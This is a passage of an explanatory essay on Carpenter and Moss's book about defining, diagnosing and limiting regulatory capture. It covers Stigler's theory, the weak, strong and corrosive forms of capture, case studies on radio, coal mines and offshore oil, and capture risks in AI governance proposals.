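# Carpenter and Moss's "Preventing Regulatory Capture" (2013): how to define, diagnose and limit capture

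## Earlier capture theory and the book's definition

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it governs at the public's expense. Critics on the American left and right have blamed it for the financial crisis of 2007–2009, for oil spills and for mine explosions. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily, that it comes in degrees, and that governments can limit it without abolishing regulation. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist and David Moss a historian of economic policy, both at Harvard. Their book has seventeen contributors and came out in October 2013.

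Concern about regulatory capture predates the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would lean further toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled the ICC. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, from an observer who may have had a stake in the matter.

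Political scientists built a theory around such material in the 1950s. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a wasting of the body), Samuel Huntington (1952) described a commission in decline and dependent on the railroads. He proposed moving its regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, and defended the proposal in *The ICC Re-examined*. In 1955 Marver Bernstein proposed a life cycle for all such commissions, from gestation and youth through maturity to "debility and decline". In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, the judge Richard Posner (2014) objects that this image suggests natural ageing, whereas Bernstein described a takeover from outside.

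George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, went further in 1971, arguing in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, and firms offer politicians votes and money in return for the use of those powers. Firms usually seek control over the entry of rivals above all, because they would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

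In 2009 Congress was designing a new agency to protect consumers of financial products. Policymakers kept asking their academic advisers how to keep industry from capturing the agency, according to *Preventing Capture*, a publication of the Tobin Project, a Massachusetts non-profit that brings scholars and policymakers together. Carpenter, Moss and the law professor Steven Croley offered what guidance they could, decided that existing research was inadequate, and began recruiting authors for the book in 2010.

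### The charge of over-diagnosis

Carpenter and Moss argue that much writing on capture stops at evidence that justifies suspicion but does not prove capture. They compare the usual allegation to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days before his death. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but it is not enough to convict him.

Carpenter and Moss trace the habit of diagnosing capture too readily partly to a rule of inference that Stigler set out in 1975. He held that a law's announced goals are a poor guide to why it exists, so analysts should infer its purpose from its actual effects, by looking at who gained. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners and organisations that represent them is practically certain to succeed. Stigler's rule therefore cannot distinguish captured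 agencies from others.

Two of the editors' examples illustrate the rule. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and concluded that some firms were using regulation to prey on others. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms, having paid to comply with a federal limit on cotton dust, no longer asked for changes to it. He wrote that the cost of compliance presumably now kept newcomers out. His explanation may be right, but his observation would also fit a rule that survived through inertia, through public support, or because the filibuster and the presidential veto make almost any American policy hard to change.

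Stigler's own statistics have the same weakness. He compared the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, roads were better and the average railroad haul was longer. He attributed the last result to the railroads' influence. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so railroads had the most reason to fight for tight limits where hauls were short. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay Carpenter's alternative explanation that thinly populated states need long rail hauls to reach their inhabitants, and heavy trucks put fewer people at risk there. A legislature that cared only about safety could therefore also have set looser limits where hauls were long.

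Stigler had better evidence, but he gave it only one sentence. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Road safety hardly explains a limit that depends on whether a truck competes with a train. His second study, of when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and dentists, was weaker, and he admitted its results were "not robust".

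Other scholars had tested the early theories and found evidence against them. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their entire lifetimes and reported results contrary to Bernstein's life-cycle theory. Barry Weingast (1978) studied how Congress funded several agencies and found signs of influence by groups other than producers. He tentatively concluded that this ruled out both the life cycle and the idea that legislators had designed the agencies as cartels.

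Stigler's article still has value because it made scholars ask who wanted regulation. Before it, as Cary Coglianese recalled in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary, they tended to treat regulation as an almost natural response to market failure. Stigler also wrote that large industries do not always get their way, a qualification that many of his readers dropped.

### From diagnosis to deregulation

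Carpenter and Moss care about the error because people who believe capture is inevitable and complete will see removing the regulation as the obvious cure. Their main example is "The Regulation of Entry" (2002), in which Simeon Djankov and three co-authors compared countries' rules for starting a business. The study allowed for two possibilities, good regulation that serves the public interest and bad regulation that is captured. The data fit the second better, and Djankov and his co-authors concluded that strict entry rules brought no visible social benefit and seemed to profit mainly politicians and bureaucrats.

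As the editors acknowledge, the article did not call for abolishing such rules. But Djankov and his colleagues at the World Bank later built a programme that urged governments to ease them and tracked which ones did. Carpenter and Moss object to considering only two possibilities, because a rule can partly favour special interests and still leave the public better off than no rule would. Their objection does not establish whether any particular licence or permit is worth keeping, so each has to be checked.

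The historian William Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, disputes capture theory's assumption that reformers built agencies without seeing that business might take them over. He argues that Americans had worried about private interests corrupting government since the founding of the republic, and that the progressive reformers who shaped modern regulation aimed much of it at corporate influence. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Failures of Capture Scholarship*, infer from this history that reformers created agencies partly to get around legislatures in which special interests already had too much power. If so, abolishing an agency may return its decisions to the legislature, where the problem began.

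Philip Wallach, a Brookings Institution fellow who reviewed the book, thinks this history gives the 1970s too little credit. He writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that capture theory had its share of "overwrought theory and shoddy empirics", yet gave Ted Kennedy and Jimmy Carter common ground with Bob Packwood and Ronald Reagan. He relies on *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, and is amazed that the volume never cites it. In their account, the heads of the criticised commissions came to accept the critique and began the reforms themselves, Congress followed, and industry resisted surprisingly little. Officials dismantled anti-competitive rules for airlines, interstate trucking and long-distance telephone calls, and Wallach sees a consensus that the public benefited.

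This is a strong defence of the policy but gives less support to the theory. The case for cheaper flights rested on the rules' effect on travellers, and it would have held whether or not the airlines had captured anyone. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that Stigler's theory, in which established firms acquire regulation to keep rivals out, does not easily explain why so much of that regulation disappeared within about a decade of his article.

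### The definition

Carpenter and Moss think part of the confusion comes from using "capture" as another word for corruption, influence or regulatory failure. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and in favour of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favour is not enough to count as capture. The shift can happen in the statute or in the way an agency applies it, and by any means, such as money, threats or a slow change in how regulators see the world.

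Carpenter and Moss decline to define the public interest. Some people would infer it from the repeated choices of democratic majorities or their representatives, and others would calculate it with the tools of welfare economics. Anyone who alleges capture must choose an account of the public interest and defend it. Carpenter and Moss call such an account a *defeasible model*, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. For example, "Airline regulation should keep fares as low as safe operation allows" qualifies because a reader can check the fares and can also object that small towns need flights. "Airline regulation should serve the people" is too vague to qualify, since nothing could count against it.

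Under the book's definition, capture requires at least some firms to knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. Benefiting from a rule is not enough, because the benefit may come from coincidence, an official's mistake, gradual bureaucratic drift, or a good rule that also happens to suit the firms. For example, a bank that gains because deposit insurance reassures its customers has not captured its regulator. Intent without action is not enough either, so a firm that hopes for lax inspection but does nothing to bring it about does not meet the definition.

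**Regulated industry** is shorthand. The editors would also call it capture if a labour union or an activist group twisted a regulation to its own ends. They focus on business because it has a special position in relation to regulation and because earlier writers did the same.

Posner defines capture more narrowly, as the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates. He does not count a statute that legislators wrote to shield an industry from competition, but the editors do.

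### What a claim of capture has to show

From the definition Carpenter and Moss derive three requirements. Someone who claims capture should:

- provide a defeasible model of the public interest;
- show that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

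Allegations of capture most often lack evidence of industry's intent and action, because lobbying against the public interest is hard to document, so writers cite motive instead. But nearly every regulated firm has a motive to want friendlier rules, including firms whose regulators ignore them, so motive cannot distinguish captured agencies from the rest. Evidence that industry benefited is also insufficient, for the reason Noll gave. Even motive and benefit together do not connect what the firms did to what the government decided.

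That link is hard to show with statistics. Carpenter (2013) observes in his chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, that several generations of researchers have found correlations between agency decisions and what industry wants, but few could show that these reflected capture. The agency might instead be representing people with a legitimate claim on it, or it might have sensible reasons to give weight to certain features of firms. The public and the industry might also want the same thing on that question.

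Carrigan and Coglianese describe an agency that learns over many inspections that certain firms obey the rules, so it spends its limited staff time on newcomers it knows less well. Established firms are then inspected less than their new competitors, as a theory of capture would predict, though the inspectors are only being sensible. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different causes leave the same visible evidence. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two causes, but dated records might, if they show what officials planned to do before the firms approached them and what they did afterwards.

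Carpenter and Moss concede that randomised experiments on capture are mostly impossible, so they ask only for evidence that industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the policy shift.

### The closest case: the Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry into the American airline business comes closest to meeting the standard. Stigler had noted in 1971 that the board had not approved one new trunk line, or major carrier, since its creation in 1938.

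A model of the public interest is easy to propose. Travellers gain from competition and low fares, and critics widely argued that the board denied them both. Someone who cares more about service to small towns could propose a different model, but the critics' model is clear enough to debate.

The shift is a little harder to show, because a board that kept newcomers out from its first year has no earlier, better period to compare with. Its conduct has to be compared with what it would have done had it followed the model. Donald Baker, of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, supported the critics when he told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that the fault lay in "the discretion the agency has and the use of it". He said regulatory agencies in general had used their discretion in favour of the industries they were supposed to regulate. On that view, the board could have let competitors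 in but chose not to.

Whether the airlines caused this is unproven. Carpenter and Moss write that proof of effective action and intent by the industry "remains elusive". Baker's testimony does not supply that proof. It is an official's judgement about regulators at large, and like Olney's letter, it identifies no request from a company and no decision that followed from one. The established airlines had a motive and they benefited, but the editors have already said this is not enough. Board members who sincerely believed that open competition would ruin the industry could have turned away the same applicants.

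### Whose public interest?

Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify, and he takes the footnote on the aeronautics board as an admission that probably no case meets the standard without controversy. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, another review of the book, says more mildly that the definition gives researchers something to investigate but also sets a high barrier. In the editors' own best example, though, the difficulty is establishing causation rather than identifying the public interest, since plenty of people agreed that the board served travellers badly.

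Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may lead them to miss real capture. They think over-diagnosis is far more common at present, and contributors who re-examined well-known cases in radio, mining and offshore oil partly support them. The trade-off suits scholars better than legislators, because someone designing an agency cannot wait for proof that industry has taken it over. The editors expect citizens and policymakers to keep making decisions with inconclusive data. An allegation that fails the test is therefore unproven, but the failure does not show that the agency is sound.

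Requiring a stated model also partly answers another of Wallach's complaints. He argues that people who allege capture can avoid explaining why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. A critic who follows the editors' rules has to give that explanation before discussing influence. Critics may not follow those rules, though, and Wallach doubts that all the book's own contributors did.

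In *Challenges in Measuring Regulatory Capture*, a post republished by ProMarket, Carpenter later suggested narrowing the argument by looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from the statute's intent and toward what industry wants.

If the statute is the standard for the public interest, a critic no longer needs a private theory of the common good, because elected representatives have supplied one. Courts also have practice in judging whether an agency has kept to its statute. But a departure from the statute does not by itself show capture, since an agency may depart from it for reasons unrelated to industry. Carpenter concedes that there are too few systematic studies of which departures come from industry pressure, and he does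 not expect courts to settle the matter. The statute may also be too vague to serve as a standard where Congress has granted an agency broad discretion, as Baker said it generally had.

The larger gap appears when industry has captured the statute itself. Carpenter and Moss note that Stigler's truck limits and occupational licences came mostly from legislatures. They add that once a law favours an industry, other forces will find it exceedingly difficult to steer its administration away from that industry. An official who strictly enforced the Texas payload rule would be faithful to the legislature's intent, whatever the railroads had done to obtain the rule. Posner could accept that result because he never called such laws capture, but Carpenter and Moss cannot, because their definition covers regulation "in law or application". To judge the Texas rule, they need a model of the public interest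 that comes from outside the statute, which raises again the dispute that Wallach describes.

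## Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of harm from capture, because proving that an industry has captured a regulation does not settle what to do about it. In *weak capture*, industry influence reduces the net benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. In *strong capture*, the influence is so harmful that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. For example, a rule that shut all new firms out of an industry and left consumers worse off on balance would be strong capture.

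Weak capture calls for reform. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter add that reformers should take into account that the existing arrangements have resisted industry to some degree. Where capture is strong, governments should either solve the problem or remove the regulation. Solving it may mean replacing the regulator, as the US Department of the Interior did with its offshore oil agency after the Deepwater Horizon spill and France did with its drug regulator after the Mediator scandal.

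The two terms were in use before the book came out. In *Corralling Capture*, an essay adapted from a March 2012 talk, the Stanford law professor Engstrom wrote that legal scholars and political scientists now spoke of strong and weak capture. The only source he cites for the terms is a draft of Carpenter and Moss's introduction, so his essay is not evidence that the terms arose independently. Engstrom spells out the remedies further. Strong capture might justify abolishing whole agencies or reviving the non-delegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to an agency. Weak capture would justify smaller changes to the design of agencies or to how courts review them. He is very sceptical of reforms that rest on a claim of strong capture.

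### The threshold between weak and strong

Moss and Carpenter express the distinction as a formula in a footnote. *B* stands for a regulation's benefits, *K* for its costs, and *C* for the loss that capture causes by reducing the benefits or adding to the costs. The Greek letter η (eta) is a cutoff of zero or more, which settles whether to choose the regulation or something else. Without capture, the regulation is worth choosing if *B* − *K* is at least η. Capture is strong if it reverses that result:

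*B* − *K* − *C* < η

The threshold is therefore *C*′ = *B* − (η + *K*). Capture is strong if the loss is above *C*′ and weak if it is below. Two hypothetical rules illustrate this when η is zero.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits (*B*) | 100 | 65 |
| Costs (*K*) | 60 | 60 |
| Net benefit without capture | 40 | 5 |
| Loss from capture (*C*) | 30 | 8 |
| Net benefit with capture | 10 | −3 |
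| Threshold (*C*′) | 40 | 5 |
| Type of capture | Weak | Strong |

Industry has destroyed three quarters of the gain from Rule A, but the public would still lose the remaining 10 if the government repealed the rule. Industry has taken much less from Rule B, but that rule's gain was small to begin with, and repeal would now leave the public 3 better off.

Moss and Carpenter also use the terms *pervasive* and *limited* to describe how far influence actually bends a regulation. Capture of Rule A is pervasive but weak, while capture of Rule B is limited but strong. They expect pervasive capture to be strong more often than not, though the association is far from perfect.

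*B* − *K* − *C* is the net benefit of the rule as it now stands, so an analyst can decide whether Rule B is worth keeping without knowing how much of its poor performance is due to industry. To call the rule strongly captured, the analyst must also show that it would have been worthwhile without industry's influence. Carpenter similarly writes in his ProMarket essay that inefficient regulation is not by itself evidence of capture.

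The formula and the verbal definition agree only when the cutoff, η, is zero. Suppose η is 15, perhaps because the same staff and money could produce a net benefit of 15 elsewhere. The threshold for Rule A drops from 40 to 25, so its loss of 30 now counts as strong capture. But the rule still leaves the public 10 better off than no regulation would, which the verbal definition calls weak capture. Rule B would have failed the new cutoff even without capture, so capture did not cause it to fail. Anyone who sets a cutoff above zero needs to say what alternative it represents.

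Carpenter and Moss do not always keep the two scales separate. In a footnote to their introduction, they describe weak capture as a slight departure from the regulator's best guess at the public interest, and strong capture as regulation largely or wholly in the service of a special interest. This distinguishes limited from pervasive capture, yet they allow in the same footnote that regulation motivated wholly by industry's interests could still be weakly captured. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter again uses pervasiveness as the measure, calling capture strong when industry effectively writes and carries out policy. Strong capture in this sense does not imply that the public would gain from repeal, and Carpenter says there that capture alone rarely justifies full deregulation.

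Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is far less common. They report that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find, but their three-part test makes any degree of capture hard to prove. They also suggest that weak capture is nearly universal without having applied the test to most regulatory systems. In the introduction, they present this claim more cautiously, as a prior belief that the book's case studies partly support.

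### Capture that weakens regulation

Stigler and the scholars before him worried mainly about *entry-barrier capture*, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that firms today more often want fewer or weaker rules. In what they call *corrosive capture*, organised firms make regulation less robust "than intended in legislation or than what the public interest would recommend". A rule becomes less robust when its wording, application or enforcement makes it less strict or less costly for the firms.

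Moss and Carpenter attribute the change partly to the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation, which has made regulators of a single industry far less common. Firms may also find it easier to campaign together for lower costs than for entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. This judgement is about what industry usually asks for, not how often it succeeds.

The definition gives two benchmarks, the law's intention and the public interest, and they can conflict. Suppose truckers had persuaded Texas inspectors to ignore the 7,000-pound payload limit that protected railroads from competition. Enforcement would have been weaker than the legislature intended, but the public might have gained from cheaper freight. This would be corrosive capture by the first benchmark, but if the public did gain, it would not meet the editors' general definition, which requires a shift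 away from the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss find deregulation by an agency more suspect than deregulation by a legislature. Voters can repeatedly judge legislators who repeal a law. Officials who quietly stop applying one lack voters' approval, and they may be departing from what the legislature wants and the statute requires. Engstrom doubts that legislatures are much safer. He asks whether the congressional subcommittees that write bills are any less open to influence than agencies, and why Iowans tend to sit on agriculture committees.

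Engstrom also thinks capture is more worrying in individual decisions than in rulemaking. An agency that proposes a rule must usually publish it and invite comments, which alerts opponents. A decision not to enforce a rule attracts less attention, and agencies have long made such decisions without court review. He illustrates how little outsiders can see with the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. The Justice Department decides which of these suits to join, and even Congress had no overall view of its choices until Engstrom built the first large dataset. He does not claim that anyone had captured the department.

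### Federal regulators and state mortgage laws

One of Carpenter and Moss's examples of plausible corrosive capture comes from mortgage lending before the financial crisis. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. The regulators were the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw federal savings institutions, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. When national law displaces state law, it is called *preemption*. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* lists predatory lending, cash-machine fees and insurance sales by banks among the subjects of the disputed state laws. Federal regulators acted through regulations, informal opinions, guidance and court briefs, so Congress did not have to vote.

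The record includes a dated request from named companies, a kind of evidence that the editors could not find for the Civil Aeronautics Board. According to the OCC's *Preemption Determination and Order* (2003), the agency was responding to National City Bank, National City Bank of Indiana and their lending subsidiaries, which had asked whether Georgia's Fair Lending Act applied to them.

The request is evidence that the industry acted, but it does not show that the banks changed the OCC's mind. The agency may already have held its view. When it issued a general rule the following year, the OCC (2004) wrote that a federal court, the Office of Thrift Supervision or the OCC itself had already ruled against most of the types of state law it listed.

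The public interest is also in dispute. The OCC's *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010) defends uniform national standards as the core of a banking system dating from the 1860s, and credits that system with open markets, sound practices and efficient service. The 2004 rule also introduced federal standards against predatory lending, and a critic would have to show that those standards protected borrowers less well than the state laws did. The statutory benchmark does not settle this, because Georgia's legislature wanted its law to bind lenders, while the OCC believed that federal law exempted national banks.

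Carpenter and Moss mention another way to weaken regulation, which they call *regulatory arbitrage*. A bank can choose its markets or legal form so that it comes under the least rigorous regulator, without any official having to change a rule.

### What to compare a hollow rule with

Corrosive capture is hard to classify as weak or strong. The definition of weak capture compares a regulation with no regulation, but a rule that industry has corroded to nothing is about equal to no regulation. Suppose inspectors almost stop enforcing Rule A, so that its benefits fall from 100 to 5 and its costs from 60 to 5. The public has lost the entire net gain of 40, yet repeal would leave it no better or worse off. With η at zero, the loss is exactly at the threshold between weak and strong capture. If the inspectors enforced the rule slightly more, the capture would count as weak.

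Carpenter and Moss deal with this by also comparing existing regulation with a replacement regime. If a new agency could produce a net benefit of 30, the hollow version of Rule A would be strongly captured, and the remedy would be effective regulation rather than repeal.

The second comparison is easy to abuse, however, because someone can nearly always imagine a better regime. Measured against an ideal replacement, even the original Rule A, with its remaining benefit of 10, would count as strongly captured. The comparison is useful only if a government could actually set up the replacement, after allowing for the cost of the change and industry's likely influence over the new agency. The net benefit of that replacement could serve as the cutoff η in the formula, although Moss and Carpenter do not say so.

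An ineffective rule can also be worse than no rule if people rely on it. Olney thought the railroad commission was useful to the railroads because its nominal supervision satisfied the public. Carpenter (2014), in *Corrosive Capture?*, notes that a regulator with the power to keep products off the market can give the public false confidence. Repealing such a rule would at least remove the false assurance, though a working replacement might do more good.

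### Whether to keep the term

Posner thinks of capture as a war that firms wage on an agency and win, "turning the agency into their vassal". He argues in the book that this no longer describes most disputes over regulation. The older commissions governed single industries and could run them like cartels. Newer agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, deal with a subject across many industries, and firms mostly want them to be less strict. Posner therefore suggests that scholars might retire the term "regulatory capture" for clarity. Moss and Carpenter agree that regulation has changed but prefer a broader definition that keeps the term relevant.

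They can reply more strongly by using Posner's own image of a company winning a war against its regulator. A company that subverts an environmental agency until the agency stops enforcing the law has also won such a war, even if the company has no interest in keeping competitors out. His objection works better against people who use "capture" for ordinary lobbying over how strict a rule should be.

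Wallach finds Posner's suggestion sensible and suspects that the editors have a political reason for rejecting it. He argues that the old theory of capture served deregulation and that the editors want a new version to serve "reregulation", so they are giving a new meaning to a word that has already proved persuasive. He also thinks they apply the concept selectively. One contributor attributes opposition to federal tobacco regulation in the 1990s to the tobacco industry. But Philip Morris lobbied for such regulation in the following decade, and Wallach complains that the contributor dismisses the explanation the old theory would give, that the company wanted to hold back new competitors.

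Whether corrosive capture occurs does not depend on the editors' motives. But Wallach's charge points to a weakness in the definition, because anyone who favours stricter regulation can describe a lenient rule as less robust than the public interest recommends. Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show industry's intent and action protects against this, since it applies to every kind of capture and to people who want more regulation as well as those who want less.

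### Capture as an argument against a central AI regulator

People cite the risk of capture both for and against AI regulation. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* were mainly concerned that industry influence would leave AI regulation absent, weak or too focused on certain goals. The first two are corrosive outcomes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the older worry about entry barriers, warning that technology companies promote their internal practices as standards that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet.

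In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a single government regulator for the most advanced AI systems. Citing Carpenter and Moss's book, he says that capture need not be corrupt and often arises from routine contact between regulators and firms.

Ball, however, is less worried about AI companies than about the groups whose business AI threatens. He thinks technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades. Healthcare, education, law, finance and the media all have reasons to slow AI down, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Such a rule would resemble occupational licensing as Stigler described it, in which people already in a trade limit competition from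 newcomers. It could also meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which is not limited to the regulated industry.

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer under that body would then lose its protection.

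Ball identifies people with a motive to influence a central regulator. To tell whether capture would be weak or strong, he would also have to estimate whether the regulator, once influenced, would still prevent more harm than its delays and restrictions caused. If it would, capture would be weak, which would be a reason to design the regulator better. Ball wants private bodies to oversee AI instead of a central regulator, so he would also have to show that they would do better, even after allowing for attempts to capture them. Capture is only part of his case, since he also argues that government agencies adopt new technology slowly, that Congress may underfund them, and that companies may not trust them with sensitive information.

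Private bodies carry their own risk because developers who can choose their regulator can engage in the kind of arbitrage Carpenter and Moss describe in banking. Ball's penalty, revocation, gives developers a reason to avoid a lax body. But in his example, the commission acts only after a model has caused major harm. Revocation would also punish careful developers for another company's failure, so the commission might hesitate to use it. Ball calls it "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. He also concedes that private bodies will need experts from the AI industry, some with a financial stake in it, and suggests making these experts sell their holdings or keeping recent industry employees off the boards.

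Some American states have begun to adopt related schemes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 letting the state approve private bodies to evaluate AI systems, though developers do not have to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is exposed to capture because it now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what evaluators test and what they can publish. The Illinois audits have not begun, so they have not yet produced the record of decisions needed for a comparison with a central regulator.

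## Case studies and later claims put to the test

"Preventing Regulatory Capture" re-examines four regulators that critics had accused of serving industry, or that seemed likely to: the commission that allocated radio frequencies in the 1920s, the coal-mine safety inspectorate, the offshore oil agency, and the Food and Drug Administration. Another contributor studied federal transport rules using her own definition of capture, and her result is harder to interpret.

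### Radio frequencies in 1927

By the mid-1920s American radio stations were crowding one another's frequencies. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 to bring order, but the commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which could have relieved the crowding. The economist Thomas Hazlett later treated this as a classic case of capture, in which existing stations kept the band narrow to keep competitors out.

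Moss and Decker (2014), in *Capturing History*, object to how scholars build accounts like this one. If a historian uses Stigler's rule of inference to work out what the broadcasters wanted, and an economist then cites that history in support of Stigler's theory, the argument is circular. Evidence for the theory has to come from elsewhere, such as what people said and did at the time.

The commission held public hearings in March and April 1927, and Moss and Decker went through the testimony group by group. Hazlett had relied heavily on a single magazine, *Radio Broadcast*. According to Wallach, the wider record shows that many groups opposed a larger band. Engineers expected interference from the new channels. Amateur operators did not want to lose more of the usable spectrum to commercial stations. As ProMarket explains, manufacturers worried that stations might move to wavelengths that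 radios already in people's homes could not receive.

Moss and Carpenter write that every major interest group supported the commission's decision against expansion, while Wallach reports that broadcasters were split and that some of them were among expansion's strongest supporters. Both accounts pose a problem for Hazlett's argument. If Wallach is right, the commission had no single industry demand to obey. If Moss and Carpenter are right, listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, so the commission had plenty of reason to refuse expansion without any pressure from the stations.

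A faction of broadcasters could still have lobbied in private, which public hearings would not record. But the third part of the editors' test requires evidence of industry's intent and action, and Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture here at "essentially zero". The second part, a shift in policy away from the public interest, is also in doubt. If the public interest lay in clear reception on existing sets, there was no such shift. Someone who cared more about long-run competition might call the refusal a mistake, but that alone would not make it capture.

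### Coal-mine safety

From 1891 to 2006, Congress tended to pass mine-safety laws after miners died. Critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal inspectorate, see the same pattern in its enforcement. They say the industry usually dominates the inspectors, who neglect prevention until a disaster, become strict for a while and then grow lax again.

Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, offer an explanation for lenient inspection other than capture. Agency staff answer to superiors, and the superiors at the top answer to elected politicians. When those superiors leave or change their minds, inspectors change their behaviour. A lenient inspectorate may therefore be carrying out what they call "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". They call the leniency conditional because it lasts only while politicians and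 the public tolerate it.

To test this, they compared MSHA's enforcement under the Bush and Obama administrations after accidents that received different amounts of press coverage. These included the explosion at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 miners in April 2010. The analysis allowed for firms behaving strategically. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the influence of industry, and regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters.

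These results are good evidence that mining companies do not dictate enforcement. They are weaker evidence against partial capture, because the editors' test requires only that industry caused an appreciable part of a policy shift. An inspectorate can respond to both the White House and mining companies, and the companies may have helped persuade the politicians it responds to. People who elect a president because of taxes or a war have not obviously chosen fewer mine inspections, so treating the electoral mandate as a model of the public interest needs some defense.

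Shcherbakova (2021), in *Mining for Favors*, later found signs that influence does benefit firms. In her raw figures, though, mining firms that lobbied on safety law fared worse, with about 15.7 inspections a quarter, against 9.9 for firms that did not, and an average final fine of $676, against $460. But firms in trouble with inspectors have more reason to lobby, so this comparison cannot show the effect of lobbying.

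She needed something that made firms more likely to lobby without itself affecting how safe their mines were or how strictly officials treated them, so she used membership of congressional committees. When a member of Congress from a firm's state sat on a committee that oversees workplace safety, the firm was 2.1 percentage points more likely to lobby on mine safety, compared with an average of 14.5 per cent. Seats on most unrelated committees made no such difference. Using only the variation in lobbying that came from these committee seats, she estimated that lobbying cut what a firm owed the regulator by about 30 per cent, or $26,700 a quarter, and raised the death rate that firms reported by 40 per cent.

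This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation, and few would dispute a model of the public interest in which fewer miners die. The evidence still depends on the assumption that committee members do nothing for a local mine unless the firm lobbies them. Shcherbakova defends this assumption by arguing that politicians contact regulators when constituents ask them to. Her data also cover lobbying on mine-safety legislation, so they do not show whether a firm asked for lower fines.

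Her result is compatible with much of what Gordon and Hafer found. Lobbying firms received fewer citations, but their largest gain came later, when they disputed penalties before a commission independent of MSHA. A study of how inspectors respond to elections could miss most of that benefit.

### Offshore oil before the Gulf spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), with about 1,600 staff, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, regulated the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Carrigan (2014) concedes in *Captured by Disaster?* that at first glance the agency looks like the clearest case of capture in recent history. There was proof of bribery, excessive gifts, drug use and sexual misconduct involving staff and their industry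 contacts.

The agency also let the industry draft rules. SEJ's *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* reports that two weeks after the blowout, the agency completed a regulation on undersea pressure using language from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group. The agency had done the same dozens of times before. The regulation drew two favourable public comments, one from another industry group and one from BP, which had leased the rig.

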